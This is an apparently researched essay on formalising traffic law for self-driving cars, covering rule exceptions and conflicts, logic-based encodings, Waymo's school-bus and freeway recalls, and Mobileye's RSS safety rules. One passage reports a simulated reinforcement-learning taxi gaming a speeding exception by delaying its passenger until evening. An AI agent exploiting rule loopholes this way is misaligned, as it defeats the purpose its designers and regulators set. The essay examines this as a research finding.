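Article 5 of the Dutch code covers the unlisted cases and also works as an exception to the more specific rules. If keeping right would cause danger, the driver must not do it. Adding "keeping right would cause danger" to the list of exceptions above would complete it in a sense, but the list of possible dangers is just as open-ended.

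French law has a similar exception. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) quotes the rule that vehicles must stay on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency". A program could store *absolute_emergency* as a predicate, but the hard part would be deciding when it is true.

### Rules that conflict

The same paper describes a truck that has stopped to unload in a lane with a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other. Human drivers cross the line every day in such cases, and a police officer might well tell them to. A car that strictly follows the regulation stays behind the truck until it leaves.

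Read on its own, the solid-line rule creates no conflict, because the car can obey it by waiting. The conflict appears once the code also forbids holding up traffic, as the Dutch one does. A policy's author could resolve it with a permission that outranks the ban:

```
r1: solid_line                             ⇒  forbidden(cross_line)
r2: solid_line, lane_blocked, oncoming_clear  ⇒  permitted(cross_line)
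r2 > r1
```

This moves the problem into defining *lane_blocked*. A truck that is unloading and a truck at the back of a queue for a red light are both stationary, but only the first blocks the lane. A car that treats the queuing truck as a blockage will drive towards a junction on the wrong side of the road.

Most conflicts between written rules are easier to encode. In Dutch law, traffic signs take priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and traffic lights over signs about giving way. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. An engineer can turn each of these into a priority statement. Where the traffic code doesn't settle a conflict, a court may. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court held that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way regardless of the other priority rules, and an engineer can add that ruling to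 the program too. Esterle and colleagues found no stated relation between Germany's zip rule and its motorway priority rule, so those two rules need a similar decision.

### Instructions from people on the road

Dutch road users must follow instructions that authorised officials give "verbally or by means of gestures", and these outrank all signs and rules. In AOPL this would be one of the shortest rules in the policy:

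```
r(X): obl(X) if official_instructs(X)
```

But X has to be an action that the programmer has already described, and if an officer tells the toy car to reverse behind the fire engine, its program can't represent the order. Programmers can keep adding actions, but the condition is harder, because the car has to recognise that a person is an official and that the gesture is meant for this car, and work out how far "go" extends. In 2014, according to press reports, Google's cars detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels. Such a car could avoid hitting a police officer and still ignore the order to stop.

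Temporary signs at roadworks are easier to write rules for. They have standard shapes and a fixed priority relative to other signs, so the car mainly needs to detect signs that are missing from its map.

### Different codes in different places

Queensland's rule 141 forbids overtaking another vehicle on its left, as *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) sets out. The German rule that Esterle and colleagues formalised forbids passing on the right. The two rules also have different exceptions, so swapping left and right doesn't turn one into the other. For instance, the German rule doesn't apply in dense traffic, while Queensland has a special rule for vehicles that display a "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign.

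Developers therefore need a separate rule set for each code and a map of where each one applies. This takes a lot of work, but no judgement beyond what the other obstacles already require. Manas and colleagues report that the US Federal Highway Administration began a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021. They also describe an experimental system by Cai and colleagues that looks up the local law and uses a language model to interpret it for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant rule and the model outputs a recommendation to stop. The system also separates binding law from guidance. However, language models make mistakes when they translate traffic rules into logic, and a mistake in this system could affect the car's next manoeuvre.

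### Prakken's three designs

In 2017 Henry Prakken, a researcher in AI and law, used the Dutch code as a case study. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) recounts the three approaches he distinguished for making a car conform to traffic law. Each has a cost:

| Design | How the car comes to comply | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Engineers design and check the system in advance so that it can't behave unlawfully. | They can't foresee every situation on an open road. |
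| Reasoning | The car has the law in explicit form and works out what is lawful as it drives. | It won't recognise an exception that nobody entered. |
| Training | The car learns lawful behaviour from many examples. | Developers can test the result but not guarantee it. |

The reasoning design needs a formal version of the law. Prakken argues that the other two designs need one as well, because engineers have to know what they are guaranteeing or testing, and they often can't match a behaviour to a single article. Suppose a car picks the fastest lane in a motorway jam. One article requires it to keep right, another lifts that duty in jams, and an official's instruction can override both. He suggests writing down the rules and priorities as they stand in the traffic code, then having a program convert them into a version where each rule lists its own exceptions, so that engineers can link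 a behaviour to a rule.

For open terms, Prakken considers letting a car reason from earlier court decisions, a method that researchers have developed for other areas of law. He doubts that it would work here, because the Dutch cases on traffic liability are too varied to yield firm conclusions about how to drive. He would rather have industry and government agree on working standards, like the braking threshold for yellow lights, which needn't capture a term's full legal meaning. This is probably his most practical proposal, but it would in effect let the people who set the standards decide how careful a car must be.

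Even a complete set of traffic rules would leave out some of what the law requires of drivers. Under Dutch liability law, the owner of a car that hits a pedestrian or cyclist nearly always has to pay, even if the driver broke no rule. Courts expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes, and almost never excuse a collision with a child under 14. A self-driving car designed to avoid liability would slow down near a group of children, whatever the speed limit.

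### Defeasible deontic logic in Queensland

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* also mentions Bhuiyan, who modelled Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. Like AOPL, this logic has strict rules, defeasible rules and a way to rank them. It adds *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but never establish one, and operators for obligation [O], prohibition [F] and permission [P]. It is also sceptical, meaning that if two defeasible rules conflict and neither outranks the other, it draws neither conclusion. Tummala and Inclezan's program would instead produce two answer sets.

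Rule 143(2) concerns a vehicle that displays the "do not overtake turning vehicle" sign and is signalling and turning right. Other drivers must not overtake it on the right "unless it is safe to do so". In simplified form:

```
r1: sign, turning_right, signalling_right        ⇒  [F] overtake_right
r2: sign, turning_right, signalling_right, safe  ⇒  [P] overtake_right
r2 > r1
```

The logic handles the word "unless" well, but "safe" has to be defined separately. Bhuiyan and his colleagues wrote database queries by hand for each condition, 38 for the five rules in their worked example. The queries used existing engineering formulas for safe distances and lane changes to decide whether overtaking was safe. In the example, the program forbade the car to overtake a long vehicle because the program had no fact showing a clear view of approaching traffic.

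The team then compared the program's results with people's judgements. They created 40 overtaking manoeuvres in a driving simulator, 16 of them clearly legal or illegal and 24 close to the program's thresholds. Thirty-two drivers, including eight driving instructors, watched videos of the manoeuvres, and ten people judged each one. Their judgements of legality matched the program's results 84 per cent of the time in the clear cases and 59 per cent in the borderline ones.

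The team regarded agreement near 50 per cent as ideal for borderline cases, since people should find them hard. But a badly placed threshold can produce the same figure. Suppose the program requires a gap of 10 metres and a viewer would require 15. At 9 metres both call the manoeuvre illegal, and at 11 metres only the viewer does, so they agree half the time. The clear cases, with gaps of perhaps 1 metre and 20 metres, wouldn't reveal the error either. The experiment supports the program's handling of plain cases and says little about whether it has found the right meaning of "safe". (Nobody tested how well the viewers knew the rules, so some of the disagreement may be their fault.)

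### A taxi that may stop where others may not

An exception can have exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) handles these with *formal argumentation*, in which a program records arguments and which ones attack which. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats this with the remaining arguments until nothing changes.

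In the main example, an automated taxi faces a ban on stopping on the road. The taxi company contributes the argument that the ban should not apply because the vehicle is a taxi. Law enforcement contributes a counterargument that holds if there is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. In that case, the program rejects the taxi company's argument and the ban applies. Otherwise, the taxi may stop. AOPL could express the same chain with three defeasible rules and two preferences, but the argument graph also shows whose argument prevailed. Processing a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took about 6 milliseconds.

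The taxi learns to drive by trial and error. It estimates future violations and future reward separately, and compares actions by violations first, using reward only to break ties. Suppose a customer is nearby, a car park is free and the speed limit is 50 km/h. Stopping on the spot would earn 100 points and driving to the car park at 70 km/h would earn 80, but each involves a violation. The taxi therefore drives to the car park at 50 km/h and earns 60.

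In a simulated grid of 100 squares, the taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. Then Alcaraz removed the penalty for time spent before picking up a passenger. Speeding was banned except when a customer was late, and the program counted any customer riding in the evening as late. The taxi learned to wait until evening to pick up its passenger so that it could speed. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes ways to reduce it. The taxi complied with every rule as written, since the exception applied no matter who caused the delay. A traffic court would presumably have considered whose fault it was.

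### Rewriting the code for machines

Lawmakers could also change the text. Schwammberger and Vaz Alves use the term *Digital Highway Code* for a version of the UK Highway Code meant for automated vehicles. They describe a trade-off between changing the existing code as little as possible and making it understandable to automated vehicles.

These aims can be far apart, as in Rule 171, which requires a driver at a stop sign to stop behind the line and "wait for a safe gap" before moving off. An earlier temporal-logic version keeps this wording and, like the version of Rule 170, leaves "safe gap" undefined. A digital code could make the rule easy to check by specifying a gap in seconds for each approach speed. But human drivers at the same junction would still use their own judgement, and a car that waited for the specified gap might be stuck for a very long time in heavy traffic.

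Formal versions of traffic law could help lawmakers even if cars never run them. Prakken points out that a program could search a formal version for conflicts that the traffic code's priority rules don't resolve. The legislature could then settle those conflicts before a car encounters them.

### Does the rule apply, and may the car break it?

People often treat exceptions to traffic rules and violations of them as the same thing. Manas and Paschke define an exception as a rule not applying or being overridden by another rule, and a violation as someone breaking the rule. Yet they describe making way for an ambulance at a red light as a permitted violation. If the law permits it, it is an exception by their own definition.

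The distinction matters because the two questions need different tools. The meaning of "safe gap" is unclear, and a numerical threshold can help settle it. The meaning of the solid line behind the unloading truck is clear, so the question is whether crossing it is justified. A threshold can't help a car decide that. Penalties and rule rankings can, but they don't define a safe gap.

The law sometimes treats a justification for breaking a rule as an exception to it. For example, a Dutch driver who carefully passes a red light to get a wounded person to hospital can rely on a general principle that sets aside a criminal provision when this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. To apply this principle, a program would have to weigh the interest against the risk, which requires judgement.

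The argument for letting a car break traffic rules is that they exist to keep people safe and moving, and a car that waits behind a truck for an hour rather than break a rule serves neither aim. It may also hold up everyone behind it, which can itself be an offence. Prakken concludes that rules should guide a car's behaviour rather than govern it, since people accept some illegal driving, such as going slightly over the limit in a line of cars that are all doing so. This example is weaker than the truck, because a car can keep to the limit in fast traffic and still reach its destination, so the case for speeding is mostly one of convenience.

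Part of the case for strict obedience is the risk of letting a car make exceptions. Alcaraz warns that if a program only subtracts a penalty from the reward, a large enough reward will outweigh any violation, and the taxi that waited for evening shows that a learning system can exploit even a narrow exception. A human driver who misjudges an emergency commits one violation, but the same fault in a fleet's software can recur in every car. The manufacturer would also have little protection in court. In the Netherlands, liability depends largely on whether someone broke a rule and whether harm followed, and judges seldom accept a plea of exceptional circumstances.

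Legislators have mostly chosen something in between for human drivers. The French, Californian and Queensland provisions quoted above each contain a broadly worded "except" or "unless", and Dutch officials can lift a rule on the spot. None of these provisions allows a driver to break a rule merely to save time. This approach suits a design like the one in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, in which a separate rule system reports what the rules require to the car's decision-making software, which may be opaque. If the car departs from that advice, there can be a record of the rule and of the decision to break it.

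More rules could settle nearly all conflicts between written provisions and the differences between jurisdictions, and could set thresholds wherever the car can err on one side without breaking another rule. They could also partly solve the problem of the solid line. For example, a legislature might let cars cross it to pass a vehicle that has stood still for a minute, provided the road ahead is visibly clear for 150 metres. That would cover most delivery vans, but not a fallen tree just before a bend, where the car can never see 150 metres of clear road and has to weigh the risk of crossing against the consequences of waiting.

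## Why do cars on the road break rules that are clear?

Deciding whether to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm takes no judgement, unlike deciding whether a car stuck behind an unloading truck may cross a solid line. All 50 US states require cars to stop for the bus, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes. Yet two school districts, in Atlanta and Austin, counted 26 times that Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses between May and the start of December 2025.

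The Texas rule is section 545.066 of the state's Transportation Code. A driver who approaches a school bus that has stopped with its visual signals on must stop and remain stopped, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents.) Rule 5 of the Traffic Norms Domain, Tummala and Inclezan's toy city, is a simplified version:

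| | Texas law | Rule 5 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A school bus has stopped for students with its signals on. | A school bus has stopped. |
| What the car must do | Stop before reaching the bus and stay there. | Not move. |
| When the duty ends | The bus moves off, its driver waves the car on, or the signals go off. | The bus is no longer stopped. |
| Exceptions | Mainly cars on the other side of a physically divided road. | None. |

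The toy rule is stricter in one way because it would hold the car behind an empty bus parked with its lights off. But neither version contains a word like "reasonable" or "safe", and a camera can in principle detect nearly everything the Texas rule depends on. The third row matters most because, in the cases that Waymo and the regulators describe, the car usually slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on too early.

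### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. The bus's lights were flashing, its stop arm was out on the left, and another arm was out at the front to keep children from walking too close. The car stopped, then steered around the front corner of the bus, crossed in front of it, and drove away along its left side, passing both arms while students were getting off.

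This description comes from *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, on 17 October. NHTSA had only one media report to go on, but it thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

School districts soon reported more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's district reported six since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district documented 19. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes one of these, in which a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still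 in the road.

On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would comply with the request and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to stop operating at those hours. The company filed a recall on 10 December.

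### Why the cars drove on

Waymo gives its explanation in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from impeding "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do, and rolled it out widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

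| Software | Are the bus's signals on? | Does the car calculate that it is in the way? | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | Yes | No known case | Waits |
| August release | Yes | Sometimes | Drives on |
| November fix | Yes | Possibly still | Should wait |

Two faults seem to have combined here. The calculation was presumably wrong in most cases, since a bus that is loading children isn't trying to go anywhere. But the error led to a violation only because clearing the way took priority over staying put. The software apparently had that priority before August, but it did no harm because the two duties hadn't yet conflicted. The November fix changes the priority, so the car should stay put even if it calculates that it is in the way.

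In a policy written in AOPL, this would be a pair of conflicting obligations, one to move and one not to. Inclezan's checker can find such a pair, but only if someone tests a state in which both conditions hold. An engineer who assumes that nobody can impede a stationary bus has no reason to test that state. (Waymo hasn't said whether these features are written rules or learned behaviour, so the comparison may be loose.)

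If Waymo's cars were already checking their planned trajectories against traffic law, the check did not reject these. It may not have covered school buses, or it may have relied on the same faulty predictions.

The explanation also can't cover every case if the first Atlanta incident was in May, as the district's count suggests, because that was three months before the software that Waymo blames.

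The filing attributes 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to this fault. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. This figure can make failures seem rare because there was no school bus on most of those miles. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, which NHTSA requested in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA also asked when a Waymo car, or a remote worker helping it, may decide to pass a stopped bus.

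### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and an empty Waymo car was coming the other way. NTSB's preliminary account gives this sequence:

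1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

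The Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Four of the five passed while the Waymo was standing still. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

The car evidently had some form of the rule, because it stopped and then sent a question about the condition that triggers the rule. A person had to judge whether that condition held, and got it wrong. The preliminary report doesn't explain why. The wording of the question may have contributed, since it combines two questions (is this a school bus, and are its signals on?) and a "No" could refer to either.

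A cautious rule for missing information wouldn't have prevented this. Tummala and Inclezan's program would keep a car waiting while the status of the signals was unknown, but the worker's "No" would replace "unknown" with "false" and let the car proceed.

Asking a second person a second question would delay the car by a few seconds, but it would probably be a better safeguard than making the car stay put whenever its cameras still detect an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answers. Waymo uses remote assistance for cases where the car's own reading may be wrong. If the car could always overrule the worker, it might wait indefinitely for a bus that had broken down with its arm out.

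### School buses after the fix

Austin's school district counted its twentieth citation on 1 December, two weeks after the fix was complete. The NTSB also lists an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency began looking into another incident from 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

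Waymo told Reuters that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is some evidence of improvement, at least in Austin, where the bus in the January incident carried cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. But the evidence is limited, because schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and decides to issue one.

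The January incident also shows why the fix could work as designed and still leave violations. The fix changed what the car does when it calculates that it is in the way of a bus, but in January the car drove on because a person had told it that the signals were off. NHTSA hasn't yet established how many of the later incidents had each cause.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once there is proof that its software breaks traffic rules. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars in Austin instead of refusing the district's request outright. Waymo has responded to the criticism by citing its overall crash record, which doesn't show whether its cars obey this rule. Keeping the cars off the road for a few hours each school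 day would have guaranteed compliance, but they couldn't have carried passengers during those hours.

### Freeway construction zones

On freeways, Waymo did suspend service. It had found its cars driving into lanes and ramps that were closed for construction, where the legal position is again clear:

| Date (2026) | Place | What happened | Cause given in the recall filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. | The cars did not recognise the signs. |
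| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. | Wrong priority "and/or" failure to recognise the zone |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure. | Not covered, because the filing is from July |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. In it, Waymo says the cars could drive into a construction zone at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The report doesn't specify which of these faults affected each of the seven cars in May.

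The repair depends on whether the planner ranked its rules badly or the car failed to recognise that a rule applied. Suppose a planner ranks keeping clear of other vehicles above staying out of closed lanes. If traffic slows ahead, the planner may send the car between two cones to gain a little more room, even though it has correctly identified the cones. (Waymo hasn't published its ranking, so this is only an illustration.) A better ranking would keep that car in its lane, but it wouldn't help a car that hasn't recognised the closure, because the planner would never apply the rule about closed lanes.

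Waymo's remedy addressed both faults by improving how the car recognizes construction zones and ranking them higher relative to other hazards. The car now also slows down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, without waiting for confirmation. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one. Knowing about a closure in advance can make up for a sign that the cameras miss, as long as the construction crew keeps to the plan.

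The school-bus recall covers software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025, so Waymo treated that fault as recent. But the construction-zone recall goes back to March 2022, which suggests that the weakness had existed for years and that Waymo discovered it only after it had started driving passengers on freeways.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026 and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The incident near Burlingame happened a little over four months later. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any freeway in the state. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents had happened after the corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

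A DMV spokesman called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Both statements can be true, since workers in a closed lane usually have little protection if a car enters it. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply, and continued testing with people behind the wheel.

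### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The DMV's order also cited a 6 November incident during a *traffic break*, in which a highway patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic further ahead, for instance to let a crew remove debris. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past the patrol cars, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

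When motoring journalist Mack Hogan first encountered a traffic break, he didn't know what it was, but he slowed down because an officer swerving about with the lights on "probably isn't looking for a race", as he writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. He didn't need a rule about traffic breaks as long as he understood that the swerving was an instruction meant for him.

The Waymo may have behaved this way because its software has no representation of a traffic break, in which case a rule was missing. Or the software may have a general rule about obeying police but have failed to interpret the weaving as a command. The June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", so that improvement would not have applied if the car detected no such zone on Interstate 280.

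On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and Waymo was still working on a fix. The other concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the software update for this fault on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

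The hidden officer illustrates a problem that the toy city doesn't have. A logic program can carry a fact forward until something changes it, so an officer's instruction would stay in force while a van blocked the view. Software that relies mainly on what the sensors currently detect could lose the instruction when it loses sight of the officer. Waymo hasn't said whether its car lost the instruction this way.

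### Sorting the failures

Each of these cases fits at least one of four types of failure. The car may have no rule for the situation. It may have a rule but fail to recognize correctly whether the rule's condition is met. It may recognize this correctly but give another rule priority. Or a person may give the car a wrong answer.

| Case | Type of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Wrong priority, set off by a wrong prediction | Waymo's filing (the wrong prediction is partly inferred) |
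| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Wrong human answer | NTSB's preliminary report |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Failure of grounding | Waymo's filing |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, 18 May 2026 | Wrong priority, failure of grounding, or both | Waymo's filing |
| Collision after an officer was hidden from view | Failure of grounding | Inferred from Waymo's short description |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280 | Missing rule or failure of grounding | Inferred from the car's behaviour |
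| Closed lanes on US 101, 5 November 2026 | Not established | – |
| Other school-bus cases after the fix | Not established | NHTSA is investigating. |

Even the documented causes are mostly Waymo's own account. The law requires the company to file these reports, which gives it a reason to be accurate, but outsiders can't check its explanations against its software because the software isn't public. NHTSA has asked for video showing the cars' planned paths and predictions, and for a brief explanation of each decision that led to a potential violation. That would allow a more independent judgement.

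None of the documented causes is a missing rule. The cars slowed down for school buses, and the construction-zone filing lists priorities and recognition as causes. More traffic rules would therefore have prevented few of these violations. The traffic break is the most likely exception, but a general rule to obey the police would have been enough if the car had recognised the order.

Some repairs are also easier to check than others. Waymo can test a changed priority by simulating a stopped bus with the relevant predictions switched on. A failure to recognise a construction zone is harder to rule out, because crews lay out cones differently at every site. This may be part of why cars were still entering closed lanes after the June remedy, although Waymo hasn't yet explained the November incident.

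### How violations get on the record

Violations involving school buses are unusually well documented because buses carry cameras and school districts review the footage. Most other traffic violations are recorded only if a police officer, a passenger or the company notices them. Until recently, an officer in California who stopped a driverless car could not issue a traffic ticket because there was no driver to cite.

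Since 1 July 2026, new state regulations have allowed officers to issue a *notice of AV noncompliance* (AV means autonomous vehicle) to the manufacturer, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The notice covers moving violations, such as running a red light, and gives the regulator a record of violations that caused no crash.

The notices matter mainly because the DMV can restrict a company's permits. It can limit the company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The November order restricts where Waymo's cars may drive under its permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). Waymo has to show that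 its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will consider lifting the order.

A human driver who enters a closed lane gets a ticket, while every driverless Waymo in California lost access to freeways because of a handful of cars. This is a much broader response than a fine for each violation, but it makes sense if the cars run the same software, since a fault in one is probably present in the others.

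Another of the new powers avoids part of the grounding problem. Local emergency officials can send manufacturers an electronic "do not enter" zone, and the manufacturers must direct their cars to leave the area within two minutes. The cars then receive the boundary as data and don't have to recognise cones, tape or a waving officer. The power is only for emergencies, but a similar feed of lane closures could presumably do the same for construction zones if crews kept it up to date.

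### Tesla

NHTSA is also examining traffic violations by Tesla's driving system. In October 2025, it opened a preliminary evaluation, the same first stage as in the Waymo school-bus case, over reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes for oncoming traffic. The evaluation started with 58 incident reports, according to BGR. A human driver was supposed to supervise the system in these cars, so each violation also involved a person who didn't intervene in time.

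The agency has since opened a separate investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi, one day after the car launched in Austin, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Opening an investigation does not establish that there is a defect or what caused it.

If NHTSA finds a defect in Tesla's system, the cause may be harder to explain than in Waymo's case. Waymo could name two duties and say which one wrongly took priority, but Tesla's end-to-end network learns its priorities from recorded driving. Engineers could show that such a network runs red lights in certain conditions and retrain it until it no longer does, without ever finding out whether it had failed to detect the light or had learned to give something else priority.

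## Does a car that keeps the rules make transport safe and efficient?

In Tummala's example, the car has to obey traffic law, protect people and carry a passenger across a busy city. Each aim needs its own measure. Researchers measure compliance by counting broken rules, and safety by counting crashes and injuries, usually per mile. They measure efficiency by travel time and the number of vehicles a street can carry.

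A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026 broke a clear rule but hurt nobody. Safety sometimes requires breaking a rule, as when a car has to cross a lane line to avoid an obstacle. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives avoiding the crash priority over staying within the lane line, as long as the car doesn't cause a different collision.

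### Five rules for not causing a crash

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a rule set that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its five rules are, in slightly different words:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and don't force it.
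4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

None of them mentions a speed limit or a stop sign. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* treats such explicit rules as the easy part, because a self-driving car "will never exceed the speed limit and will always stop at a stop sign". But the robotaxis that passed school buses and entered closed freeway lanes suggest that following explicit rules isn't so easy.

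RSS is meant for the implicit rules. In tort law, people have a duty to take reasonable care when they might harm others, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a mathematical interpretation of that duty. It had to match how people judge careful driving, and engineers had to be able to prove that a car follows it. It also had to be useful, meaning that the car must not block traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be careful, but it would hardly ever change lanes in a busy city.

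RSS requires a car that never *causes* a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It doesn't require a car that is never in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. The only way to rule that out is to keep the car off the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues preferred proof to test mileage because testing would take too many miles. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. If society expects self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, a developer would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate it, and start again after every change to the planning software. The thousandfold target is their own guess, and showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles.

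### The following distance

For the first rule, RSS gives a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

```
d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)
```

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_own or harder, and the front car brakes at b_lead at most. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

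This is the distance formula that Maierhofer and colleagues use for German law, except that RSS also allows for the car still speeding up when the one in front brakes. When the gap becomes too short, RSS gives the car ρ seconds to react, after which it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, provided the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_lead.

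Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during its reaction time of 0.5 seconds. It then covers at most about 10.4 metres while reacting and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², needs 25 metres, so the minimum gap is about 43 metres.

If each car is 5 metres long and everyone keeps exactly the minimum gap, the number of cars that can pass in an hour is 72,000 metres divided by the gap plus 5:

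| Own braking | Assumed braking of the car in front | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m | 3,700 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 68 m | 1,000 |

Changing one braking value can cut a lane's capacity by more than half, even though the rule and its proof stay the same. Choosing 8 m/s² for the car's own braking also has drawbacks. The car may not be able to brake that hard on a wet road, and the duty to respond makes it brake that hard whenever the gap is a little short, which passengers and the driver behind would dislike.

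Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to set the parameter values. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up, describes in its subtitle a provable method for eliminating accidents "without Compromising Traffic Throughput". The guarantee requires everyone to comply with RSS, and whether throughput suffers depends on the values chosen.

### What critics and standards add

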